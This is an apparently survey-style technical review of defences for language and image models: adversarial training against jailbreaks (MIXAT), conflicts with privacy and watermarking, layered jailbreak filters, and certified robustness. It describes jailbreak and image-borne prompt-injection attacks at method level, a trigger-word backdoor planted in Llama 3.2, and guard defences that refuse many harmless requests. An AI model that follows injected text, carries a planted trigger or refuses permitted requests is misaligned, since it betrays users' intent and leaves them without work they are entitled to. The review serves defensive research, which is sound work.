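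The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. The first four columns of figures give attack success rates on 40 harmful requests. The column for at least one success is the counterpart of union accuracy, so 15% there means every attack failed on 85% of requests. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered in XSTest, a test for needless refusals.

| Training | Persuasive paraphrase | Repeated rewording (PAIR) | GCG suffix | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
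|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embeddings only | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Alternating | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Stacking (MIXAT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Stacking with GCG added | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

The row for embeddings only is the MIXAT team's own training run, so it differs slightly from the earlier figures for CAT.

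Paraphrase training does little against GCG suffixes, and embedding training does little against rewording, so neither gives much protection alone. Either way of combining them cut the share of requests broken by at least one attack from about 70% to below 25%. This is much better than the result with images, where training on several norms usually reduces robustness to each somewhat. The difference may be because the right response to all these attacks is the same, a refusal, so learning to resist one interferes less with learning to resist another.

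The difference between alternating and stacking is less certain, since 22.5% and 15.0% are only nine and six requests out of 40. But the result was similar for Llama 3 8B, with 37.5% for alternating and 25.0% for stacking.

Adding GCG as a third attack cut the remaining failures on Zephyr-7B from six requests to three. It also raised the training time on one H200, a data-centre GPU, from about two hours to 16 and the estimated cost from $11 to $80, even though only 10% of the training samples used GCG. Without GCG, MIXAT took about 50% longer per step than embedding training but less time in total, mainly because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760.

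The protection also depends on computing new attacks as the model changes. When the team generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, the failure rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 25.0% to 52.5%.

The main drawback of MIXAT is that trained models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest's harmless requests that sound dangerous, Zephyr-7B refused about 1% before training and 26% after. Larger and newer models were worse affected. The share of these requests answered fell from 98.0% to 40.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 98.8% to 47.2% for Qwen2.5 32B. The Qwen model did resist attacks well, with at least one attack succeeding on only 7.5% of harmful requests. MMLU scores barely changed, so they don't reflect the increase in refusals.

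Developers can partly adjust this after training. MIXAT uses LoRA, so they can multiply the correction AB by a number λ before adding it to the original weights W₀:

$$W = W_0 + \lambda AB$$

Setting λ to 0.5 averages the original and robust models, which share an architecture and a starting point. For Zephyr-7B, values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, so a developer could try several settings without retraining the model.

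## Adding other defences to an adversarially trained model

Resisting altered inputs is rarely a developer's only concern. A hospital may also have to keep its patients' records private, and a company may want to prove that a rival's model is a copy of its own. Many developers also put filters around a finished model. Defences can interfere with each other in several ways:

- Both change the same weights, so training for one partly undoes the other.
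- One relies on a weakness that the other removes.
- One raises a risk that the other should lower.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed research on how a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others. They found that adversarial training makes it easier to find out whose data a model trained on, to reconstruct that data and to copy the model. It also widens the gaps in accuracy between classes. Their explanation is that defences change how much a model memorises individual training examples, which many attacks exploit.

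They also propose a guideline for predicting side effects. It lists factors that rise or fall with each defence and each risk, such as the size of the model or how differently it behaves on training examples and on new ones. If a defence and a risk move in the same direction with a shared factor, the defence should raise the risk. For example, adversarial training shares six factors with membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Four of them point to a lower risk and two to a higher one, but experiments found a higher risk. The guideline gives the right answer only if the user knows which factor matters most, so it is better at explaining known effects than at predicting new ones.

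### Differential privacy

Membership inference can harm people. If every record in a training set comes from a patient with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record is in the set also learns their diagnosis. Adversarial training helps the attacker because the model also memorises altered versions of its training images, which makes its behaviour on the training images more distinctive. More training data reduces the problem.

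The standard protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. If M is the training procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, and O is any set of possible results, it requires

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\ \le\ e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

Here ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the perturbation budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Including one person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and almost 3,000 times as likely when ε = 8, apart from the δ allowance.

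The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and then adds noise. With a cap of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The cap limits how far an unusual example can move the weights.

DP-SGD and adversarial training work against each other. According to Duddu and colleagues, DP-SGD leaves training examples closer to the boundary between classes and makes the loss less smooth, so adversarial examples are easier to find. It can also mask the gradients, which makes a model look more robust than it is. The effect depends on the settings, though, and some models trained with DP-SGD were fairly robust.

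*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) reviews attempts to combine adversarial training with differential privacy. Hayes and colleagues found that putting both into one training objective made the model generalize worse. Bu and colleagues changed the min-max objective so that the privacy guarantee still held, and another team combined DP-SGD with randomized smoothing, a certification method. Other researchers got a better trade-off by training on public data, then fine-tuning on the private data. That approach seems the most natural for pretrained models, since a developer could do most of the compute-intensive robust training before using any private records.

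The effect on privacy also depends on what the attacker wants to know. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for measuring such interactions and tests whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer a person's race or sex from a model's output. On census records, the attacker's accuracy rose by only about two points for either attribute. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one budget but only to 67.8% at a larger one, with wide error margins. The results showed no consistent effect, and the face models were not very robust anyway.

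### Watermarks and stolen models

A developer can watermark a classifier by adding a small pattern to some training images and giving those images a chosen label. If a suspect model also gives that label to images with the pattern, it is probably a copy. The watermark is a deliberate backdoor and works only if the model memorises the pattern. Adversarial training suppresses such backdoors, and Szyller and Asokan found in 2023 that it made these watermarks ineffective.

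Duddu and colleagues report that a watermark made from adversarial examples can survive adversarial training if its perturbations are larger than those used in training. Alternatively, the model's owner can leave the model unchanged and alter a small share of its answers, so that a thief who trains a copy on those answers also copies the alterations. Duddu and colleagues tested this second method with an adversarially trained classifier of clothing images. The stolen copy reproduced all the altered answers, and the original's robust accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 76.6% in their test without a watermark. Altering a model's answers can't make the model itself more robust, so the rise must come from differences between the training runs or the attacks.

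Fingerprinting identifies a copy of a model from features the original already has. One method checks whether two models behave as if they had trained on the same data, and it works with adversarial training. Another uses adversarial examples that fool both the original and its copies, and it fails when either the original or the copy is robust.

Adversarial training may also make a model easier to steal. Waheed and colleagues trained copies on the answers of robust models and measured how often each copy agreed with its original. On faces, agreement rose from 88% to nearly 100% as the training budget grew. But the originals also got worse, and the share of matching answers that were correct fell from 84% to 66%. Agreement may have risen partly because a model with less varied answers is easier to imitate.

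Differential privacy also suppresses backdoors, but only small ones. Waheed and colleagues planted a trigger word in the training data of Llama 3.2 3B, which they fine-tuned to classify 67,349 short texts as positive or negative. These are the attack success rates:

| Records with the trigger | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
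| 3,367 | 100.0% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD limits the influence of each record, but a model can still learn the trigger from thousands of records that influence it in the same way. It could probably learn a backdoor-based watermark this way too. The stricter privacy setting lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and the looser one by at most 2.

### Predicting which defences conflict

Testing every combination takes a lot of training, so Duddu and colleagues devised a short set of rules, called Def\Con, to predict conflicts. For two defences applied in order, it works as follows:

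1. If both act at the same stage (before, during or after training), predict a conflict if the later one changes the whole model or dataset. Otherwise, predict none.
2. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier one relies on a weakness such as backdoors. If it doesn't, predict no conflict.
3. If it does, predict a conflict only if the later defence reduces that weakness.

The rules predict that a backdoor watermark will conflict with adversarial training, because the watermark is added to the data before training and relies on a weakness that adversarial training then reduces. They predict no conflict if the developer marks some of the model's answers after adversarial training, which doesn't rely on such a weakness.

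The rules were right for seven of eight pairs of defences with published results. Duddu and colleagues then trained models with 30 new pairs, using small images of clothing and faces, and the rules were right for 27. Only eight of the 30 pairs conflicted, so always predicting "no conflict" would have been right for 22. The rules predicted five of the eight conflicts, with no false alarms. A simpler rule, under which defences conflict only if they act at the same stage, predicted none of the eight. Adjusting the settings later removed one of the three conflicts the rules had missed.

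Another of the rules' wrong predictions was that pruning would not harm an adversarially trained model. Pruning removes parts of a trained network that seem to respond to backdoors. Robust accuracy fell from 76.6% to 46.0% on clothing and from 37.4% to zero on faces, and no combination of settings the team tried fixed this. The team suspects that the weights that store backdoors overlap with those that resist adversarial examples. Clean accuracy rose to about the level of an undefended model, which also suggests that pruning had undone much of the adversarial training.

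The team left out pairs in which both defences act during training, such as adversarial training with DP-SGD, because these would need a modified or unusual training procedure. The rules predict that adversarial training and DP-SGD conflict, but nobody tested this.

### More computation at inference

A model can also use more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning step by step. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reasoning made OpenAI's models more resistant to many text attacks. It helped much less with altered images, which fooled a version of o1 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most.

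In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra computation helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input. They compared three versions of LLaVA-1.5: one with an ordinary CLIP encoder, one with a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, and one with ΔCLIP and adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255.

In one experiment, an image contained text meant to take over the model's answer, and a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 altered the image to make the takeover more likely. The researchers added an instruction to ignore any text in the image and measured the attacker's loss after 300 steps, where a higher loss means a less successful attack. With ΔCLIP, the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1. With FARE, it made almost no difference (7.0 and 7.2), and with the ordinary encoder, the attack succeeded despite the instruction.

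Another experiment asked about the shape, colour or texture of an object while PGD pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The prompt told the model to trust an accompanying description over the image, and the team increased the computation simply by repeating the description. The table shows the average number of PGD steps needed for success across 12 tests:

| LLaVA with | 16/255, no description | 16/255, repeated five times | 64/255, no description | 64/255, repeated five times |
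|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| ΔCLIP with adversarial tuning | Over 100 | Over 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The description helped the most robust model far more than the others. FARE benefited mainly at the smaller budget, which is closer to the one it was trained with, although its results varied a lot between tests. At a budget of 64/255, a successful attack on the most robust model had to make a round ball look like a cube.

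This defence is rather artificial, because the repeated description contains the right answer. If a developer already had a reliable description of every picture, the model would have little need for the picture. The experiment still shows that a robust encoder lets the model follow its instructions under attack.

McDonald and colleagues also tested ordinary step-by-step reasoning on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool commercial models. The models chose among 30 possible labels:

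| LLaVA with | Clean, direct answer | Clean, with reasoning | Altered, direct answer | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| ΔCLIP with adversarial tuning | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On altered images, the gains from reasoning were statistically significant in the team's test only with FARE and ΔCLIP. But the gain was 13 images with the ordinary encoder and 19 with FARE, so the evidence that reasoning helps FARE more is weak. The choice of encoder made a much larger difference than reasoning did. Larger models did not make up for the lack of a robust encoder. With 1,000 possible labels, reasoning raised accuracy on altered images from 27.0% to 27.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B and from 13.0% to 18.0% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B.

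The most practical result is for InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-weight model already trained to reason at length. Reasoning for thousands of tokens added little robustness at first, but helped significantly once the team fine-tuned the model's image encoder with FARE's method. On one picture of a weevil, the robust version mentioned the insect's snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

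### Layered defences against jailbreaks

Filters around a language model don't change its weights, so they can't undo adversarial training. An input guard blocks suspicious prompts, an input modifier rewrites the prompt or adds a safety reminder, and an output guard checks the finished answer. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 such defences against five attacks that worked well on undefended models. They chose these from 19 attacks, which included added strings of tokens, requests disguised as harmless tasks and rewording by another language model.

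Their main measure is the average relative fall in attack success. If one attack drops from 100% to 10% and another from 20% to 10%, the relative falls are 90% and 50%, which average 70%. This is more generous than counting the requests that at least one attack breaks.

They measured usefulness by how often a language model acting as judge preferred the answers to those of a reference model. They recommend three combinations:

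| Defences | Size of guard models | Average fall in attack success | Change in usefulness | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a prompt modifier and three output guards | 43.1 billion weights | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 35.1 billion | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Two small input guards | 7.1 billion | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

The second combination looks like the best choice for most purposes, since the first adds less than three points of protection but more than four times the delay. Prompt modifiers did little by themselves, reducing attack success by at most 30.5%. Combining guards sometimes had almost no drawbacks. WildGuard alone reduced attack success by 79.9%, and adding the smaller PromptGuard, which has only 86 million weights, raised that to 86.7% with no further loss of usefulness.

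Luo and Han measured these falls on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a different set of harmful requests. The two larger combinations still cut attack success by 92% to 100%. They also blocked 7% to 8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with none before. This is much less than the 26% that Zephyr-7B refused after MIXAT training, although the models differ. Luo and Han did not test defences that retrain the model, so it is unclear how much these filters would add to an adversarially trained model.

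### Refusals, lost accuracy and delay

A single usefulness score can hide serious problems. In July 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured the side effects of 11 defences on six open models. These are some of their results for Mistral 7B:

| Defence | Unsafe requests accepted | Everyday requests refused | XSTest harmless prompts refused | Maths accuracy | Law accuracy |
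|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 55% | 24% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 43.3% | 11.6% | 55% | 24% |
| LlamaGuard | 25.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 55% | 9% |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 44% | 24% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 80.8% | 1% | 23% |

Self-Defend makes the model examine a request before answering. It blocked almost all requests, including most harmless ones. SmoothLLM answers several slightly altered copies of each prompt, which raised response time and energy use by more than 400% on Llama 3.1 8B.

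Zhang and colleagues found that a perplexity filter, which blocks statistically unusual text, refused over 40% of everyday requests on all six models and barely reduced the number of unsafe requests accepted. These results make it hard to accept their recommendation of perplexity filters as the safest default for general-purpose assistants. The filter did preserve accuracy on the maths and law tests, but those tests don't measure its main drawback, which is that it refuses so many everyday requests.

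LlamaGuard refused few everyday requests, but accuracy on law questions fell to 9%, and on Llama 3.1 8B accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 15%. Both of Luo and Han's larger combinations include LlamaGuard as one of their output guards. Their test of general instructions might not reveal a failure on legal or medical questions, although the two teams may have used different versions of the guard.

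The type of defence also affects how well a combination works. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested 28 defences on LLaVA-1.5 and found two main effects. Safety reminders and safety training make the model more likely to refuse any request, harmful or harmless, whereas rewriting the query can help it tell the two apart. For example, if a model refuses 40% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a safety reminder or safety training might raise these rates to 70% and 40%, while rewriting the query might change them to 60% and 5%.

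Stacking several reminders, or adding them to safety training, made the model safer but less helpful. Combining reminders or safety training with query rewriting balanced safety and helpfulness better. This could matter for adversarially trained language models, which often refuse too much already. Another defence that makes the model refuse more requests of every kind would probably make that worse.

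### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to many of these results is that the researchers chose the attacks in advance. A real attacker can study the finished system and search for inputs that get past every layer, so testing against a fixed set of attacks tends to overstate how well a combination works. AutoAttack exposed the same problem in evaluations of image classifiers.

Duddu and colleagues adapted their evasion attacks by tuning AutoAttack separately for each combination. They also tried several loss functions and random starts, and reported the lowest robust accuracy. McDonald and colleagues ran PGD against each complete model with the defensive text already in the prompt. But the Attack-Bard images were fixed, so all the evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps comes from attacks that could not be adapted to it.

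Luo and Han let attackers make between 5 and 80 attempts per request, depending on the type of attack, but did not redesign the attacks to get past the guards. They acknowledge that using undefended models to choose attacks may miss some that target particular defences. Long and colleagues used existing test sets, and Zhang and colleagues used plain unsafe requests with no attacker.

Whether layered defences fail on the same requests could make a large difference. Suppose a model complies with 20% of attacked requests and a filter misses 10% of harmful ones. If these failures are independent, only 2% of requests get through both. If the model complies with every request the filter misses, 10% get through, and an attacker who can adapt will look for requests that get past both.

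## Certified robustness for image classifiers

A certificate holds even against attackers who adapt to the defence. To certify an image classifier, researchers either calculate limits on what the network can output or average its answers over copies of the image with random noise added. Calculating useful limits usually requires a network trained for that purpose, while averaging can work with a pretrained one.

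### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the range of values that each unit in a network can take when the input varies within the budget. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, it tracks the middle of each range, μ, and half its width, r:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b \qquad\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, a common nonlinear unit, replaces negative values with zero, so IBP does the same to both ends of the range.

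Take an image with two pixel values, 0.6 and 0.4, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1:

1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ range from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. A linear layer computes 2x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂. The middles are 0.8 and −0.2, and both half-widths are 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The ranges are therefore 0.5 to 1.1 and −0.5 to 0.1.
3. After the ReLU, the ranges are 0.5 to 1.1 and 0 to 0.1.
4. Suppose the correct class leads the other class by the first unit minus three times the second. The lead is at least 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is above zero, so no permitted change can alter the answer.

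The smallest lead an attacker can actually cause is 0.5. IBP gives 0.2 because it combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, and no single input produces both. A simple example of this error is y = x − x with x between −1 and 1. IBP treats the two copies of x as unrelated and gives a range of −2 to 2, although y is always 0.

The error grows with depth, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Consider a layer that turns a pair (a, b) into

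$$\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Applying this layer twice gives back the original pair, but IBP widens the ranges by a factor of √2 each time. After ten layers, the output equals the input, but the computed ranges are 32 times too wide.

### Training for tight bounds

Adversarial training doesn't make a network easy to certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a seven-layer network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The network had 88.7% clean accuracy and 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a leading verification program could not certify any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit.

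Certified training instead computes the loss from the bounds. It takes the cross-entropy using the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. In the example above, the guaranteed lead of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.60, while the true worst case of 0.5 would give 0.47. Training can lower this loss by making the network more robust or by tightening the bounds, for instance by avoiding weights that cancel each other out. But this excludes many functions an ordinary network could learn, so accuracy falls. With the same seven-layer design and budget, plain IBP training gave 67.5% clean accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and a proof covers.

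Researchers have developed several kinds of bounds that are more precise than plain intervals, but training on them usually gives worse results. Melis and colleagues cite work by Jovanović and others that attributes this to sudden jumps in the loss, which make it harder to optimize. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) also cites theoretical results showing that networks certified with intervals can in principle approximate any continuous function, but that interval certification has fundamental limits.

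### Mixing bounds with attacks

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and an interval bound overestimates it, so newer methods train on something in between:

- SABR runs a PGD attack, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the result. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, the box might extend just 0.8 levels in each direction.
- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and a PGD attack for the rest.
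- MTL-IBP adds the two losses together, with weights of 1 − α for the attack and α for the bounds.
- CC-DIST also trains the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher" network.
- AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues propose, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP. It compares the network's output on an attacked image with the teacher's output on the clean one.

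The weight α can be very small because interval losses are large. For example, with an attack loss of 1, an interval loss of 30 and an α of 0.02, the total loss is 0.98 + 0.60 = 1.58, and the interval term makes up over a third of it.

After training with these mixed losses, a verification program still has to prove robustness, because the losses themselves don't. SABR's small box, for example, leaves out most of the permitted changes. The program splits the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU is active. In principle, this can determine whether the classifier is robust on any image, but the number of cases can double with each additional ReLU.

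Melis and colleagues compared the methods using the same seven-layer network design:

| Training | CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean | Certified | CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean | Certified | TinyImageNet at 1/255, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 26.8% | 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% | 30.6% | 21.0% |
| TAPS (better of two versions) | 77.1% | 64.2% | 50.0% | 35.3% | 30.6% | 22.3% |
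| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% | 27.7% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% | 43.8% | 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

Mixing attacks into training helped a lot at small perturbation budgets. At 8/255, it beat plain IBP, a method from 2018, by several points in clean accuracy but only about half a point in certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also found that recent progress was smaller than reported, especially at larger budgets. They tuned each method automatically across a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, whereas most papers compare one hand-picked setting per method. Many older methods had been poorly tuned. SABR was generally better when clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP was better for certified accuracy.

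The main limit on certified accuracy for these networks is now the networks' own robustness rather than weak proofs. At 2/255, AD-CERT's network withstood AutoAttack on 68.4% of images and the verifier certified 65.1%, so the verifier missed few robust images. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.4%, from a specially designed network, compared with 73.7% measured accuracy for the adversarially trained record holder.

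Interval-based training is also limited in scale. In 2026, the largest of its usual benchmarks is TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide, and the usual network still has only seven layers.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, certified networks with one and two billion weights on full-size ImageNet by bounding a different quantity. A network's Lipschitz constant, K, is the most that its output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. If the sign of a score f(x) decides between two classes, no change shorter than

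$$R = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

can alter the answer. A score of 0.8 certifies a radius of 0.8 if K is 1, but only 0.08 if K is 10.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on K, but it is usually far too high to be useful. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so each has a constant of 1. The layer that widened the intervals by a factor of √2 is orthogonal, and ten copies of it leave every ℓ2 length unchanged.

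Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of extra computation. LipNeXt updates each matrix by a small rotation, which it can approximate with a few matrix multiplications. It shifts some of the features by one position to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel whose edges wrap around, the only convolutions that preserve all lengths are shifts, with or without a change of sign.

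The two-billion-weight design certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, with 57.0% clean accuracy. A version trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network of this kind. At the smaller radius, an earlier network with 86 million weights reached 40.7% when its training data included generated images, so the improvement there is less impressive. Still, certified accuracy kept rising with size. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the network's width raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%.

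A developer can't apply this method to an existing network, because the network has to be designed to keep K low throughout. Hu and colleagues avoided attention, the central operation in transformers, because it has no simple Lipschitz bound.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier because it never looks inside. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If f is the base classifier, the smoothed classifier is

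$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=c\big], \qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the top class under noise, p₂ is an upper limit for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022), in *DE-CROP*, explain that in practice people assume the runner-up gets all the remaining probability. With p for the lower limit on the top class, this gives

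$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If p is 0.5 or less, the method gives no certificate.

A flat boundary shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the base classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary, and 90% of the noisy copies land on the "panda" side. The original image is then 1.28σ from the boundary. An attacker who moves it that distance straight towards the boundary makes the vote even. The proof shows that for any other base classifier with the same 90% vote, overturning the vote takes at least as large a change to the image.

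The certificate covers ℓ2 changes, so a radius of 0.5 guarantees little against ℓ∞ attacks. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by one brightness level is already an ℓ2 change of about 1.5.

### The cost of sampling

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples and chooses a lower limit that is wrong with at most a small probability, usually 0.001. Even if all n samples agree, the limit stays below 1:

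$$p = 0.001^{1/n}$$

With 100,000 samples, the lower bound on the top class's probability can reach at most 0.99993, which caps the certified radius at 3.8σ. With 10,000 samples, the cap is 3.2σ. Ten times as much computation raises the cap by only 0.6σ, so the practical way to certify larger changes is to add more noise.

Computing a certificate takes tens of thousands of passes through the network, while an ordinary prediction takes one. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100. At that rate, a certificate using 100,000 samples takes about two minutes, and certifying the 10,000 test images takes about 337 GPU-hours per noise level. A prediction without a certificate can use perhaps ten samples.

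Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering this chance would take many more samples. The second claim is weak, because with 100,000 samples that all agree, lowering the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the certified radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The number of forward passes smoothing needs is a more serious drawback.

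### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificate is useful only if the classifier still recognises images under heavy noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet image typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194, hundreds of times the radii that smoothing certifies. Most ordinary classifiers misclassify images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

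A classifier trained at one noise level often fails at another, so standard practice is to train a separate model for each. In *Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a model adapted to noise of σ = 0.25 scored 75.8% on ImageNet at that level, 37.5% at σ = 0.5 and 0.2% at σ = 1. Less noise gives higher accuracy but certifies smaller radii, so a developer who wants both has to keep several models.

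In 2019, Salman and colleagues combined smoothing with adversarial training in a method called SmoothAdv. It attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier, looking for an ℓ2 change that lowers the correct class's average probability over several noisy copies. The base classifier then trains on the result with noise added. Carlini and colleagues list the gains:

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Noise training | SmoothAdv |
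|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43.0% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22.0% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49.0% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12.0% | 20.0% |

This shows that adversarial training can improve a certificate as well as measured robustness. But it takes a lot of compute, because every attack step processes several noisy copies. With four copies and ten steps, the earlier count gives 4 × 23 = 92 units, about 31 times as much as ordinary training, and the developer has to repeat the training for each noise level.

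### A denoiser in front of a frozen classifier

Another way to handle the noise is to remove it before classification. In denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, a denoiser cleans each noisy copy and an unmodified classifier labels the result. The smoothing theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form one base classifier. The early version used specially trained denoisers and certified only 33.0% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

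Carlini and colleagues replaced the special denoiser with a public diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it gradually, so they have already learned to denoise images at many noise levels. During their training, an image at timestep t has the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

where αₜ falls as t increases, leaving less of the image and more noise. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two have to be matched:

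1. Choose σ and find the timestep at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ².
2. Add noise with standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √αₜ. It now looks like an image from that timestep.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary pretrained classifier.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new noise, 10,000 times for ImageNet or 100,000 times for CIFAR-10, then count the votes and compute the radius.

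For example, the diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of σ = 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 1. The matching timestep has αₜ = 0.5, and step 2 multiplies the noisy image by 0.71.

Diffusion models normally denoise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that a single step worked better. The single-step images are blurry but mostly faithful, whereas the many-step process adds sharp details that may belong to another class. A newer sampler without random steps beat single-step denoising on CIFAR-10, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, which would make certification far slower.

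Training on many noise levels also seems to make a better denoiser. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier scored 60.1% when the images were first cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% when the denoiser was trained on the full range.

For ImageNet, the team combined a diffusion model of 552 million weights with a classifier of 305 million, without training either. The system certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier method. It certified 54.3% at a radius of 1 and 29.5% at 2, but only 13.1% at 3, about ten points behind the best earlier result. The paper's claim that the system outperforms purpose-trained models up to a radius of 2 is slightly overstated, because a 2021 method is narrowly ahead at 1.5 and 2 in the paper's own comparison.

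With 10,000 samples, noise of σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.6, so in these results certified accuracy at that noise level fell from 38.1% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.

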